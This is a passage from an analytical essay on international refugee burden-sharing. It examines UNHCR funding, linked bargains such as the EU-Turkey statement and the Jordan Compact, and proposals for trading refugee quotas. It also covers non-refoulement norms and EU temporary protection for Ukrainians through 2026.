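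When a refugee agency's budget is cut, the number of operations that survive can depend on who divides the remaining money and how. Suppose UNHCR runs ten country operations, each of which has a full budget of 100 and fails completely if it gets less than 50. Its total budget then falls from 1,000 to 400. If the agency spreads the money evenly, every operation gets 40 and all ten fail. If it closes two and gives the others 50 each, eight survive. If donors earmark half the money to fund two favoured operations in full, the remaining 200 can keep four more going, so six survive.

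Salih heads an agency that is asking for money, so he has an obvious reason to describe the danger in these terms, and he gave no figure for where the floor lies. His examples are more persuasive than the general claim. Ethiopia has already suspended registration for tens of thousands of refugees from South Sudan and Eritrea. In Chad, more than 50,000 survivors of sexual violence in Sudan's war risk losing specialised medical care and legal help. UNHCR has tried to protect its field work by cutting offices in Geneva and regional capitals, and Salih said that about 95 per cent of the staff who do protection work and help refugees find lasting solutions remain in the field.

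A funding floor, below which an operation fails, ought to encourage donors to step in. Near that floor, a small gift can save the whole operation, so even a government that cares only a little gets a lot for its money. But donors must know which operations are close to failing, and an operation may fail while they wait for one another to give.

Host governments may also stop admitting refugees when outside help falls below some minimum. The countries around Vietnam pushed boats away when promised resettlement places ran short, and Tanzania closed its border as aid declined and insecurity grew. Even if UNHCR keeps most of its field staff in place, it may be unable to help refugees whom a government has turned back at the border.

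## When have payments and linked bargains produced protection?

Countries near a war have kept their borders open more readily when a distant state shared the burden, and the distant state usually had its own reasons for doing so. In Indochina, those reasons were mainly American strategic interests. Negotiators can look for such reasons or create them. Issue-linkage ties cooperation on one matter to gains on another, and a side payment is money or another benefit given to a party to get it to cooperate.

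In the suasion game, the stronger state ranks paying at 3 and not paying at 4 when it knows the weaker state will host refugees anyway. If we again treat the ranks as amounts, and paying also brings a trade benefit worth 2, then paying is worth 5. The stronger state therefore pays, and the weaker state gets its best outcome without threatening anyone.

This works only if the benefit depends on the payment. If the stronger state would get the trade benefit anyway, it compares 5 with 6 and keeps its money.

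Betts distinguishes two kinds of linkage. Tactical linkage is a swap between unrelated matters. *Making International Refugee Law Relevant Again* (Hathaway and Neve, 1997) gives the example of several Caribbean governments that were willing to consider sheltering Haitians at the United States' request in return for diplomatic recognition, debt relief and other benefits. Substantive linkage exists when one matter affects the other. If refugees who are safe in Kenya are less likely to travel on to Europe, a European government that pays for their safety in Kenya also gets fewer arrivals, even if no agreement requires it.

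When many possible donors share the benefit from the second issue, substantive linkage brings back the free-riding it was meant to prevent. Suppose peace in a region is worth 10 to each of ten trading states, and a contribution costing 1 raises the chance of peace by five percentage points. If all ten contribute, each gains 5 on average for a cost of 1. But a state's own contribution gains it only 0.5, so each would rather let the other nine contribute.

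### Appeals to goodwill in Africa

Betts compared four negotiations that UNHCR led between 1980 and 2005, including the one that produced the Indochinese plan. He concluded that rich states paid for protection in poorer regions only when it affected their own interests in security, migration or trade. Where that connection was complicated, UNHCR also had to convince them of it.

The two African conferences met neither condition. African governments had been hosting large numbers of rural refugees since the 1960s. By 1981 the superpowers were backing opposite sides in several of the wars the refugees had fled, so few were likely to go home soon. The governments asked to be compensated for the strain on their infrastructure, and UNHCR drew up a list of projects, assuming donors would fund them out of goodwill.

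In 1981 donors pledged $560 million, but their conditions left UNHCR only about $40 million for its priority projects. It therefore capped spending at $2 million per country and paid only for basic needs such as food, water and shelter. In 1984 it asked for $392 million for 128 projects in 14 countries, and governments pledged $81 million, about a fifth of that.

UNHCR tried a form of linkage in 1984, when it argued that funding lasting solutions would save donors the cost of emergency relief later. Those savings depended on host governments letting refugees settle or support themselves, but the hosts had not promised to do so, and most of them wanted the refugees to go home.

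### Peace and trade in Central America

The International Conference on Central American Refugees was a series of meetings that began in 1987, after the Central American presidents signed the Esquipulas II peace agreement that year, and ended in 1995. It dealt with about 150,000 people who had fled the region's civil wars. UNHCR and the region's governments proposed development projects that would serve refugees and local people together, so that refugees could settle where they were or return home.

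Donors fully funded about 90 per cent of the projects. They pledged $245 million at a meeting in New York in 1990 and another $81 million in El Salvador in 1992, and the total came to about $422 million. European states and the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, gave the most.

Betts attributes this to trade. Europe wanted Central America as a trading partner, trade depended on peace, and peace depended on a settlement for the refugees. UNHCR made the link between peace and refugees clear by tying its conference to the peace agreement, which had an article on displaced people, and to the UN's economic programme for the region, which included the refugee plan as a chapter.

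The evidence is good for the link to peace but weaker for the trade motive. Betts points out that a fifth of Central America's trade was with the Community, which shows how much Europe mattered to Central America, but the region's economies were small, so the same trade must have been a tiny part of Europe's. Sweden told a meeting that its support for the conference was "inextricably linked" to its support for the peace process, but Sweden was not yet a member of the Community. A government that wants peace in a distant region may want it for the sake of the people who live there.

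The European governments also seem to have avoided leaving the job to each other, perhaps partly because much of the money came through the Community, which paid on behalf of all its members.

### Convention Plus

In 2003 UNHCR began the Convention Plus negotiations, which were meant to produce general agreements on burden-sharing that governments could then apply to Afghan and Somali refugees. Poorer states wanted money and resettlement places. Richer states wanted fewer asylum seekers to travel on to them, and they wanted this more than they had in the 1980s because many more people were now making the journey. Although both sides had something to gain from a bargain, by 2005 they had agreed on nothing of substance.

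Betts largely blames the way UNHCR designed the talks, which it divided into three strands. Canada led the strand on resettlement, Denmark and Japan the one on development aid, and South Africa and Switzerland the one on onward movement. The obvious trade was more aid and resettlement in exchange for less onward movement, but different governments discussed each half separately.

UNHCR also commissioned a survey to show that better protection for Somalis in East Africa would reduce onward movement to Europe. Many governments doubted the findings. Those that accepted the connection mostly bypassed UNHCR and made their own arrangements with particular countries or regions.

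Betts treats that choice as a consequence of UNHCR's failure, but it may also have been a cause. A government that wants fewer asylum seekers can pay to protect refugees in Kenya, but it can also tighten visa rules or pay a transit country to stop people, which may be cheaper and more certain to work. Linking protection to a government's other interests produces protection only when protecting refugees is a good way to serve those interests.

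### What four cases can prove

| Negotiation | Did protection affect donors' other interests? | UNHCR's role | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa, 1981 and 1984 | Hardly | Minor | Failure |
| Central America, 1987–1995 | Yes (trade) | Helpful | Success |
| Indochina, 1988–1996 | Yes (security) | Helpful | Success |
| Convention Plus, 2003–2005 | Yes (migration and security) | Harmful | Failure |

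In Betts's classification, both successes had a link and a helpful UNHCR, which fits his argument. But the claim that a link is not enough without UNHCR rests on a single failure, Convention Plus, and on judgements about what would have happened in the other cases. No case shows what an energetic UNHCR can achieve without a link.

The classifications also depend on judgement. The African conference of 1981 raised more in pledges than the Central American process did in eight years, although Africa had many times more refugees and donors decided where most of the money went. Hathaway and Neve cite the 1984 conference as a success, apparently because UNHCR brought governments together and measured the burden they faced, while Betts judges success by the money raised. His second condition, that donors recognise their interest in protection, risks being circular, because the easiest way to tell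 whether they recognised it is to see whether they paid.

In these cases, appeals to goodwill raised far less than UNHCR asked for. Mild concern for refugees may still have led donors in the successful cases to cover whatever part of the cost their linked interests did not justify. Hathaway and Neve think most distant states would join a sharing scheme out of self-interest, but that some would join on principle.

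### The EU pays Turkey

European governments' interest in migration eventually led to a large bargain, without UNHCR in charge. In a joint statement with EU leaders in March 2016, Turkey agreed to take back people who crossed the Aegean irregularly to the Greek islands from 20 March onward. For each Syrian it took back, EU countries would resettle another Syrian from Turkey, up to a limit of 72,000. The EU also promised up to €6 billion for refugees in Turkey and offered the prospect of visa-free travel for Turkish citizens and faster talks on EU membership.

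About 857,000 people reached Greece by sea in 2015 and about 30,000 in 2017. The EU-Turkey statement was probably not the only reason for the fall, because arrivals had been dropping since the autumn of 2015 and countries north of Greece closed the route to western Europe in early March 2016. By early 2020 Greece had sent back only about 2,100 people under the statement, while EU countries had resettled more than 25,000 Syrians from Turkey.

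The effect on protection is harder to judge. Turkey was already hosting about 2.7 million Syrians when the leaders met, so €6 billion came to roughly €2,200 each, spread over several years. The money paid for schools, health care and monthly cash support for more than 1.5 million refugees, which helped people who already had shelter. It probably didn't persuade Turkey to shelter them, since Turkey had been doing that for years with little help. People still trying to leave Syria gained almost nothing, because Turkey had largely closed its border by then.

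*Burden Sharing in Refugee Law* (Bruce-Jones, 2019) reports that critics of the EU–Turkey deal doubted that Turkey was a safe place to send so many refugees, and thought the EU was outsourcing its own obligations to refugees. The second criticism is harder to answer, because the deal provided both for payments to Turkey for hosting refugees, which is burden-sharing, and for returning people from Greece to Turkey, which is burden-shifting.

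### The leverage of a paid host

The statement also gave Turkey a much better threat than most hosts have. In the suasion game, a weak host that closes its border makes itself worse off. Turkey could instead threaten to open a border, and its own costs would fall if refugees left for Europe. This made the threat easier to believe than a threat to refuse refugees, and carrying it out would cause the one outcome that European governments were paying to avoid.

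Turkey carried out the threat at the end of February 2020, after losing soldiers in Syria. Its government announced that it would no longer stop people from leaving for Europe, and thousands gathered at the Greek land border. Greece used tear gas to keep them out and suspended new asylum applications for a month. In March Turkey stopped taking people back from the Greek islands. The next year the EU agreed to provide about €3 billion more.

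Schubert and Alsharif say in *The G2020 protocol on forced migration* that the EU's agreements with Turkey, Jordan and Lebanon face "hold-up problems", in which one party comes to depend on a deal and the other uses that dependence to demand better terms. The EU had some leverage too, because it never granted Turkish citizens visa-free travel and the membership talks stalled. Greece's response also showed that Turkey achieves little by opening its side of a border if the other side stays shut, and the people who had gone there suffered for it.

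The bargain now covers fewer people. Turkey registered more than 3.6 million Syrians at the peak. At the end of 2025 it hosted 2.4 million refugees of all nationalities, partly because many Syrians returned after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. Each return lowers Turkey's costs and weakens its threat to let refugees travel on to Europe.

Europe also paid to keep people from crossing the central Mediterranean, with much worse results. Bruce-Jones cites academics and activists who say that the EU's agreement with Libya put refugees in extreme danger, with fatal consequences. Europe wanted to reduce arrivals from both Turkey and Libya. In Turkey, that partly meant paying for schools and cash support, but in Libya it mainly meant stopping boats.

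### Jordan's work permits

In the Jordan Compact of February 2016, donors promised Jordan grants and cheap loans worth billions of dollars. In return, Jordan agreed to open as many as 200,000 jobs to Syrians, who had mostly been working illegally. The EU then made it easier for factories in certain Jordanian industrial zones to export to Europe duty-free if at least 15 per cent of their workers were Syrian, a share that was to rise to 25 per cent.

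A factory got easier access to Europe only if it hired refugees, whereas most aid is not tied directly to their employment.

But few factories used the concession in the first years. Many Syrians lived far from the zones, wages were low, and Jordanian firms had little experience of selling to Europe. Jordan had issued more than 200,000 work permits by the end of 2020, but this total included renewals, and far fewer were valid at any one time. Most permits were for work such as farming and construction, where Syrians were already employed. Permits still helped these workers, since someone with a permit has less to fear from the police or from an employer who refuses to pay.

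The EU relaxed the conditions of its concession to Jordan in 2018 and extended it to 2030. Jordan's experience suggests that a linked benefit may do little to motivate the people who would have to act, in this case factory owners, if they can't easily use it.

### Agreeing shares before the refugees arrive

One-off bargains like these take time, and refugees often arrive before states have agreed on anything. Hathaway and Neve wanted groups of states, rather than the whole world, to settle their shares beforehand. Each group would have an inner core of states near one another, which would mostly shelter the refugees, and an outer core farther away, which would mostly pay and offer resettlement. UNHCR, or any member facing more refugees than it could manage, could call a meeting, which the other members would have promised to attend. The members would then apply criteria they had already accepted.

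Hathaway and Neve compare this to insurance, which even a selfish government may want. Suppose each of five neighbours has a one-in-ten chance each year of an influx costing 100. Alone, a state pays 10 a year on average but has to find 100 in a bad year. If the five split every bill, each still averages 10 but pays only 20 when one of them is hit. (The insurance works less well if one war sends refugees to all five at once.)

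Insurance gives a distant state much less reason to join. If a sixth state with a one-in-a-hundred chance of an influx shared the bills equally, it would pay about 8.5 a year to avoid an average loss of 1. Hathaway and Neve expect distant states to join for other reasons, such as trade with the region, its strategic importance, or doubt that visas and border guards will keep refugees away forever. Their plan therefore depends on issue-linkage for most of its money, as the UNHCR conferences did.

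They also propose to make protection temporary, because they think governments avoid refugees partly out of fear that protection means permanent immigration. Refugees would go home when it was safe, and after about five years those who couldn't would receive a permanent place somewhere. They rely on a UN survey of the 1970s, in which large-scale return began within five years in about half the cases of mass flight.

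That looks optimistic now that most refugees are in protracted situations and resettlement places are scarce. Bruce-Jones objects that temporary protection would leave people's lives "on hold" and that their eventual return could separate them from family and friends in the host country. He also doubts that governments need the concession, because European states have taken very unequal numbers of refugees for years without abandoning protection altogether.

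### Trading places

In *Refugee Burden-Sharing*, Schuck (2013) revisits a scheme he published in 1997, which would let states trade their shares. An international authority would estimate how many people needed protection and give each participating state a quota. A state could pay another to host some or all of its quota. The payment could be anything the other government valued, including loans, technical advice or weapons.

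Schubert and Alsharif work through such an exchange, with quotas proportional to national income. Their figures for Germany and Jordan predate the war in Ukraine.

| | Germany | Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | 1,596,000 | 17,000 |
| Refugees already hosted | about 1,000,000 | about 800,000 |
| Balance | 596,000 short | 783,000 over |
| Yearly cost per refugee | $17,900 | $3,000 |

Germany could meet its quota by taking in 596,000 more refugees, at a cost of $10.67 billion a year, or it could pay Jordan to keep hosting them. Any price between $3,000 and $17,900 per person leaves both governments better off than they would be if the refugees moved. At the midpoint, $10,450, Germany pays $6.23 billion and saves $4.44 billion. Jordan receives $6.23 billion for hosting that costs it $1.79 billion, so it also gains $4.44 billion.

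These gains arise only if Germany has already accepted the quota. At present it owes nothing for those 596,000 people, so signing the treaty would cost it $6.23 billion a year. Schubert and Alsharif answer that Germany already spends $9.38 billion a year on preventing forced migration and could meet its quota for less. But that would save money only if the treaty made the existing spending unnecessary, and much of it presumably goes to places other than Jordan. In their example, the United States, the largest economy, doesn't join.

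Trading quotas lowers the cost of keeping a promise to protect refugees, which may make governments somewhat more willing to promise. But they still have the original reason to let others promise first. Schuck found that none of the burden-sharing arrangements he examined from after 1997 used a quota market. Instead, governments exchanged favours, which requires only two willing parties and no prior agreement on what everyone owes.

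### Is it wrong to put a price on hosting refugees?

The philosopher Michael Sandel objects that a market of this kind would change how people think of refugees. Governments would come to see them as burdens to unload or sources of income rather than as people in danger. Deborah Anker, Joan Fitzpatrick and Andrew Shacknove, three scholars of refugee law, made a similar objection in 1998. They called the scheme a "commodification" of refugees and feared it would replace legal protection with political bargaining.

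Schuck's *A Response to the Critics* (1999) rejects the charge as a label that ends debate. He argues that his plan would require every state to respect human rights, including non-refoulement, and is meant to protect as many people as possible. He asks critics to compare it with the existing system, in which poor states already receive political and material inducements to host refugees. By Schubert and Alsharif's figures, the money that supports one refugee in Germany for a year would support almost six in Jordan. In Schuck's view, anyone who refuses that comparison is avoiding a tragic choice between how many people get protection and how well each of them lives.

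The comparison leaves out what the refugees themselves would choose. Schubert and Alsharif estimate that the G20 countries waste about $55 billion a year by multiplying the 3.7 million refugees in rich countries by the difference in cost per refugee between Germany and Jordan. They therefore give no value to the better schooling or safety that a refugee may find in Germany.

The price also gives the host a motive to spend little. If Jordan receives $10,450 per refugee, its treasury keeps any of that money not spent on refugees. Schubert and Alsharif would set minimum standards and have an international body record each deal once both governments confirm it. But by then the paying government has met its quota and has little reason to complain about conditions abroad. The refugees do have reason to complain, but they are not a party to the deal. Schuck's legal safeguards therefore need an inspector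 whom neither government controls.

Lutz and colleagues point out another difficulty that carbon trading does not have, because refugees make their own decisions about where to live. A family assigned to a country where it has no relatives and no prospect of work may leave for another, and then the first country no longer hosts the people it was paid to host.

*Can market mechanisms solve the refugee crisis?* (Fernández-Huertas Moraga 2016, IZA World of Labor) proposes a plan to give refugees more say in where they go. It first divides responsibility for a given number of refugees between countries, then adds a matching system and a market in quotas. Fernández-Huertas Moraga had earlier worked on tradable immigration quotas with the economist Hillel Rapoport. In the matching system, refugees would state which countries they prefer, and countries would state which kinds of refugees they prefer.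 Similar procedures already assign doctors to hospitals and students to schools.

Matching could also weaken governments' incentive to make their countries unattractive to refugees. At present, a government that cuts benefits or delays family reunion may receive fewer refugees and save money. Under a quota with matching, refugees could avoid such a country, but it would still owe its share and would have to pay another country to host them. The plan would work less well if countries could choose refugees too, since they might all prefer young, healthy workers and leave the old and ill until last.

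Governments may also dislike letting refugees choose, but a market can be designed that doesn't require it. In 2016 Joseph Blocher and Mitu Gulati, two American law professors, suggested giving persecuted groups a financial claim against the state they fled. Refugees could transfer the claim to a country that admitted them, so they would bring an asset as well as a cost. Schuck, in *Comment on Blocher and Gulati* (2016), welcomed the idea and called the refugee problem vastly greater than when he wrote his own proposal. The claim has value only if the persecuting state can be made to pay, and a host would value a refugee from a rich oil exporter far more than one from South Sudan.

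## How far do norms and law hold protection up?

Nobody paid Chad to open its border to people fleeing Darfur, and most refugees live in countries that no large bargain covers. Governments that admit refugees often say that the law requires it or that a decent state must. Both are appeals to norms, which are shared expectations about how states should behave. A norm becomes law when a treaty or long-standing custom makes it binding.

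### Two duties of unequal strength

Article 33 of the Refugee Convention forbids states to return refugees to danger, a duty called non-refoulement, but makes an exception for people who seriously threaten the host country. States may opt out of some articles when they join the Convention, but not this one. At first the Convention covered only people who had fled because of events before 1951. A 1967 protocol removed that limit, and about 150 states have joined one or both treaties.

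The 1951 Refugee Convention mentions sharing only in its preamble, which helps lawyers interpret the treaty but creates no obligations of its own. The preamble recognises that asylum may place "unduly heavy burdens on certain countries" and that a satisfactory solution requires international cooperation. Thielemann notes that UNHCR's governing committee used almost the same words about mass arrivals in 1981. Guy Goodwin-Gill and Jane McAdam, two refugee lawyers whom Bruce-Jones cites, find a general principle that states should cooperate over refugees but no positive duty to do so.

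The 2018 Global Compact on Refugees added detail but did not change states' legal obligations. In the UN General Assembly, 181 states voted for it, and only the United States and Hungary voted against. It aims to ease the pressure on host countries, help refugees support themselves, expand resettlement and improve the conditions for return. It also created the Global Refugee Forum, held every four years, where each government decides what to pledge.

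It is much easier to tell when a state has broken its duty not to return refugees to persecution than when it has failed to share responsibility for them. If a government sends a man back to a country that then jails him for his politics, a court can identify the man, the state and the date. Most people who need resettlement never get it, but no particular state has broken a promise to any particular person. *The trade-off between admitting and paying*, an experimental study of public attitudes, draws the same contrast and concludes that, in practice, geography decides who is responsible.

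States seem to keep the duty not to return refugees better than the duty to share responsibility for them. Tens of millions of refugees remain abroad, and governments that expel them usually describe the returns as voluntary. But the law may be only part of the reason. Pakistan, Jordan, Lebanon and Bangladesh never joined the Refugee Convention, yet together they host several million refugees. Customary law may bind them anyway, but a long land border and the difficulty of expelling a million people would lead to similar behaviour even without a legal duty. In 2025 Pakistan sent back Afghans in huge numbers, and so did Iran, which has joined the Convention.

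The weaker norm, burden-sharing, also affects the stronger one, non-refoulement, which bars states from returning refugees to danger. According to *Refugee Protection as a Public Good*, early legal arguments for sharing were based on the fear that overburdened states would start to defy non-refoulement. Tanzania's behaviour in the 1990s partly supports that fear.

### Obeying the rule by avoiding refugees

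A strong rule against returning refugees does little for people who never arrive. In the earlier example, a state values one refugee's safety at 1,000 and protection costs 6,000. Suppose returning the refugee would cost the state 8,000 in court cases, criticism and damaged relations, while enforcing visa rules to keep the refugee from arriving would cost 500.

| What the state does | Its net gain |
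|---|---|
| Hosts the refugee | −5,000 |
| Returns the refugee | −8,000 |
| Prevents arrival, and nobody else protects the refugee | −500 |
| Prevents arrival, and a neighbouring country protects the refugee | +500 |

The norm of non-refoulement works once a refugee has arrived, because the state would rather host them than return them. But the state would prefer to prevent the arrival, and raising the cost of return from 8,000 to 80,000 would not change that. It would prefer hosting only if prevention cost more than 5,000, or more than 6,000 if a neighbour would step in. A state with a mild concern for refugees may therefore sincerely respect non-refoulement and still protect very few people.

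Courts disagree about whether the duty not to return refugees to danger applies on the high seas. In 1993 the US Supreme Court ruled that Article 33 of the Refugee Convention did not apply to Haitians whom the US Coast Guard had stopped there and taken home. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights reached the opposite result in a case against Italy, under the European Convention on Human Rights. Neither ruling requires a government to issue a visa.

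Governments can also keep to the letter of the rule while recognising few people as refugees. Thielemann cites figures from Ruud Lubbers, then UNHCR's head, who compared how European countries treated similar applicants in 2004. Several EU countries accepted well over half of the Chechens who applied. Slovakia, where many applicants were Chechen, granted asylum to two people out of 1,081 cases in the first nine months of that year. Lubbers also said Greece had accepted fewer than 1 per cent of Iraqi applicants even when Saddam Hussein was in power. Differences between individual applicants can't plausibly explain gaps that large.

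### Do more generous states accept more refugees?

*Between interests and norms* (Thielemann, 2003) compares cost-benefit and norm-based explanations of burden-sharing. It uses the evacuation of refugees from Macedonia during the Kosovo war, a suitable case because no rule obliged governments to offer places.

He compared EU member states' willingness to take evacuees with three signs of a wider commitment to helping people: their foreign aid, their domestic spending on social protection, and the share of asylum applicants they recognised. Willingness rose with all three, and the association was strong and statistically significant for foreign aid and recognition rates.

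There were only 15 member states at the time, and the study covers one nearby emergency, in which most of them had joined or backed the war. The measures have problems too. Governments give aid for strategic as well as moral reasons. Some, including the Dutch government, counted the cost of receiving asylum seekers as aid, so a country with many asylum seekers would look generous partly for that reason. Recognition rates are also very close to the outcome being explained, since they already measure a state's willingness to protect people.

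Wealth may also explain part of the pattern. Across 17 western European countries from 1985 to 2000, Thielemann found a correlation of 0.70 between asylum applications per resident and national income per head, and 0.43 between applications and foreign aid. He read aid there as a sign of a liberal reputation that attracts asylum seekers, whereas in the Kosovo comparison it stood for the donor's own commitment. Both readings are reasonable, but it is hard to tell them apart using aid figures alone. The evacuation is a better test of commitment because governments set the number of places.

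Thielemann still found little evidence of solidarity between EU states. The norms that mattered were about people in need. They led some governments to take in more refugees, but did not make those governments feel they owed anything to Macedonia or to each other. If that is right, a state can care about refugees while caring very little about whether governments each do their fair share.

### Do norms shape interests or follow them?

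Constructivists in international relations argue that norms help determine what a government thinks its interests are, as well as discouraging bad behaviour. *Refugee Protection as a Public Good* gives the example of the Nordic democracies, where long-established ideas of humanitarianism and international solidarity create public demand for protection. A Swedish minister under that pressure may sincerely see a generous asylum policy as part of Sweden's national interest.

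The same reasoning applies to hostility. Politicians and journalists can present arriving refugees as a danger or as victims of oppression, and the public is more likely to accept the second description if it shares a history or culture with them. The agency in charge also matters, since a security service will tend to treat refugees as a security problem, while a welfare ministry will tend to see them as people who need housing.

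The rational-choice reply is that states follow the norm where it is cheap. A country that receives few asylum seekers can afford to be generous to each of them. Thielemann cites earlier research showing that recognition rates tend to be lower where applications are higher, as the reply predicts. (Recognition rates also depend on who applies, though.)

Both accounts can explain why a government protects refugees when doing so costs little. They can be told apart when costs rise, or when a government treats two groups of refugees differently even though protecting each costs about the same. Europe has provided evidence of both kinds since 2022.

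### Europe opens to Ukrainians

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Within about a week, EU governments unanimously activated the Temporary Protection Directive, which they had adopted in 2001 after the Yugoslav wars but never used. It gives a whole group of people the right to live and work in the EU, send their children to school and see a doctor, without each person having to claim asylum. Calls to use it for Syrians after 2011 had failed. The law was the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in what governments wanted to do with it.

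The EU also let Ukrainians choose their host country, which it had never allowed asylum seekers to do. In *With open arms*, Thränhardt (2023) reports that ordinary citizens took many of the first arrivals into their own homes, and that states cooperated fairly smoothly, with hardly any legal disputes. He contrasts this with the "toxic" conflicts over distributing asylum seekers.

The Brussels Times' *EU records drop in Ukrainian protection scheme as Poland sees sharp decline* gives Eurostat's totals for 30 September 2026. The rates for Germany and Poland below are those totals divided by population.

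| | People under temporary protection | Share of EU total | Per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1,300,070 | 29.7% | about 16 |
| Poland | 858,545 | 19.6% | about 23 |
| Czechia | 391,720 | 9.0% | 35.9 |
| All EU | 4.37 million | 100% | 9.7 |

Ukrainians with temporary protection are spread very unevenly across the EU. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Record number of Ukrainians granted temporary protection in EU in September 2025* (2025), France's total fell by 240 people, or 0.4 per cent, in that month. This implies a total of about 60,000, or fewer than one per 1,000 residents. French figures mostly leave out children, but even if they were doubled, Czechia's rate would be about 20 times France's.

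Ukrainian refugees were nevertheless spread more evenly across EU countries than refugees in the Yugoslav and Syrian crises. In *A New Common Migration Policy for the EU*, a 2025 collection by Poutvaara, Lücke and colleagues, Thielemann compared the number of protection seekers per resident in each country during all three crises. He used the coefficient of variation, which divides the spread between countries by their average, so that a larger crisis does not look more unequal just because its numbers are bigger. The coefficient was lowest for the Ukrainians, although average intake was highest. He concludes that letting refugees choose where to go can produce fairer results than one might expect.

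Three crises are too few to show that choice was the cause. Syrians also went where they wanted, despite rules requiring them to stay in the first EU country they reached, and they ended up much more concentrated than Ukrainians did. Before the war, Ukrainians already had relatives and former workmates in Poland, Czechia, Italy and elsewhere, and those ties would have spread them more widely under many systems.

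### Why were governments so much more generous?

The most common explanation is identity, since many Europeans saw Ukrainians as people like themselves. Thränhardt points out that Poland welcomed Ukrainians while using extreme measures to turn other migrants back at its border with Belarus. A government following a humanitarian norm would have let both groups ask for protection. But Poland's government also regarded the crossings from Belarus as a hostile operation, because the Belarusian authorities were helping people reach the border, so its behaviour fits a security explanation too.

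EU governments saw Russia as a threat to themselves, and helping Ukrainian families helped Ukraine fight. That gave them a much larger stake than they had in Syria. Rivalry alone can't explain the welcome Ukrainians received, since most European governments were also hostile to Assad and did not open their borders to his opponents in the same way.

Visa rules also mattered. Ukrainians could enter the EU without a visa, so governments could not prevent their arrival without first taking that right away. Britain kept its visa requirement, while Ireland dropped its own within a day or so of the invasion. By 2025 Ireland was sheltering roughly 20 Ukrainians per 1,000 residents and Britain three or four, although Britain was among Ukraine's strongest supporters. Ireland's early offers of housing and benefits probably account for some of the gap, but the comparison still suggests that sympathy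 and a shared enemy were not enough by themselves.

Letting refugees choose their country probably does more to explain why the scheme ran smoothly than why governments adopted it. No government had to accept a quota, so governments avoided the argument over relocation that had divided them after 2015. Most of the adults who came were women, and governments expected the refugees to go home fairly soon, which made the commitment look smaller than it turned out to be.

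Support has lasted longer than expected. EU governments have repeatedly extended temporary protection for Ukrainians, although many lawyers had read the Temporary Protection Directive as allowing three years at most. Euromaidan Press' *A record 4.41 million Ukrainians are under EU protection* (2026) reports 7.1 million decisions to grant protection since March 2022, of which about 2.7 million are no longer active because people went home, moved on or changed status. In Lithuania, nearly 109,000 Ukrainians have registered since the invasion and just over 52,000 still hold permits, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Lithuanian government extends temporary protection for Ukrainian refugees until March 2028*.

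The EU total fell by about 61,000 in September 2026. Poland's count dropped by 80,850 and Czechia's by 6,640, while the other 25 countries together gained about 26,000. So most of the people who left Poland's count did not appear in another EU country's count that month.

In July 2026 EU governments extended the scheme to 4 March 2028 but restricted access for men of military age, as Euronews' *EU excludes military-age Ukrainian men from temporary protection* (2026) reports. Registrations had jumped in September 2025, after Ukraine allowed men aged 18 to 22 to leave. Ukraine needs soldiers and the EU wants Ukraine to hold out, so the security interest that helped open the scheme can also lead governments to narrow it. Men outside the scheme can still apply for asylum individually, because non-refoulement still applies to them.

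Governments have not decided what happens to Ukrainians in the EU after March 2028. In September 2025 the Council of the EU recommended that they prepare to move people to other permits, such as those for work, study or family. Minfin's *Українцям у ЄС готують варіанти проживання після 2028 року* (2026) says there are no common criteria and that a job or diploma will not guarantee a permit. On 13 October 2026 the European Committee of the Regions, which represents local governments, urged that returns be voluntary and safe, but it can only advise.

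### Africa's stronger promise

African governments had written the duty to share into the body of a treaty decades earlier, in the 1969 refugee convention of the Organisation of African Unity, the forerunner of the African Union. The convention defines refugees to include people who flee external aggression, occupation or events that seriously disturb public order, so it clearly covers war. It also expressly forbids states to reject refugees at the frontier. Under Article 2, a member struggling to keep granting asylum may appeal to the others, who are to take appropriate measures to lighten its burden.

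The article sets no amounts or deadline, and it names nobody to decide what is appropriate. The Refugee Law Reader, an online syllabus, describes it as an ideal without any mechanism to support it. Moving the duty from a preamble to an article evidently made little difference while its content stayed vague.

States complied better with the duty to admit people. From the 1960s to the 1980s many African states had open-door policies, admitting neighbours in large numbers and often giving them land to farm. Leaders who had fought colonial rule sympathised with people fleeing it elsewhere, and could expect many of these refugees to go home after independence. Land was also more plentiful, and most governments didn't face competitive elections. Those conditions had weakened by the time Tanzania closed its border in 1995.

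Chad and Uganda kept admitting refugees even though this cost them far more, relative to their means, than rich countries spend on refugees. That is hard to explain if states follow the norm of admitting refugees only when it is cheap, although Chad would struggle to police its long desert border with Sudan anyway. Late in 2025, Uganda's refugee minister said the country would stop granting refugee status to new arrivals from Eritrea, Ethiopia and Somalia, because international funding was short and those countries were not at war.

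### Governments try to change the rules

Until recently, governments that wanted fewer refugees mostly evaded the norm while claiming to respect it. Some now challenge it openly. In September 2025, the Trump administration called for a new approach to asylum worldwide at a meeting alongside the UN General Assembly. Under its proposals, people would have to claim protection in the first country they entered, protection would be temporary, and the host government would decide when it was safe for them to return. The first-country rule would formalize the existing imbalance, in which countries near a crisis host most of the refugees.

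European governments have mostly stayed in the treaty while limiting the protection they give under it. In 2025 Poland suspended the right to apply for asylum at its border with Belarus, and Greece suspended it for three months for people arriving by sea from North Africa. Britain announced that it would review refugees' status every 30 months and make most of them wait 20 years for permanent settlement. Early in 2026 the EU changed its rules to let member states send applicants to a safe country where the applicants have no personal connection, if the member state has an agreement with that country. In December 2025, 27 of the 46 members of the Council of Europe, which oversees the European Court of Human Rights, signed a statement asking for more freedom to control migration and deport foreign offenders.

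These moves affect refugees quite differently. A shorter residence permit in Britain leaves a refugee safe, at least until the next review, whereas suspending the right to apply in Poland can put someone back in a forest in Belarus. Governments generally still claim that their measures respect non-refoulement, which suggests that openly rejecting it still carries a penalty. If enough governments challenge the norm together, each will face a smaller penalty. In the example above, the 8,000 cost of returning a refugee depends on how other states react, and they are less likely to object to something they are doing themselves.

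Governments met in Geneva in December 2025 to review progress under the Global Compact. UNHCR reported that they and other participants had fulfilled, or were working on, about two-thirds of the goals they had set at the 2023 forum. A pledge can be money, a change in the law or technical advice, and participants report their own progress. A government that promises little can therefore easily have a perfect record. UNHCR's income and resettlement both fell sharply in 2025.

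## Can binding rules make states share? The European Union's attempts

Governments at the Global Refugee Forum decide for themselves what to pledge, and no court can make them pledge more. Members of the European Union have given up part of that freedom. Their ministers, meeting in the Council of the EU, can adopt asylum law by majority vote. The EU's Court of Justice can rule against a government that breaks the law, and the EU can pay governments that comply from its budget. If binding rules can make states share responsibility for refugees anywhere, they should be able to in the EU.

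### The country of first entry

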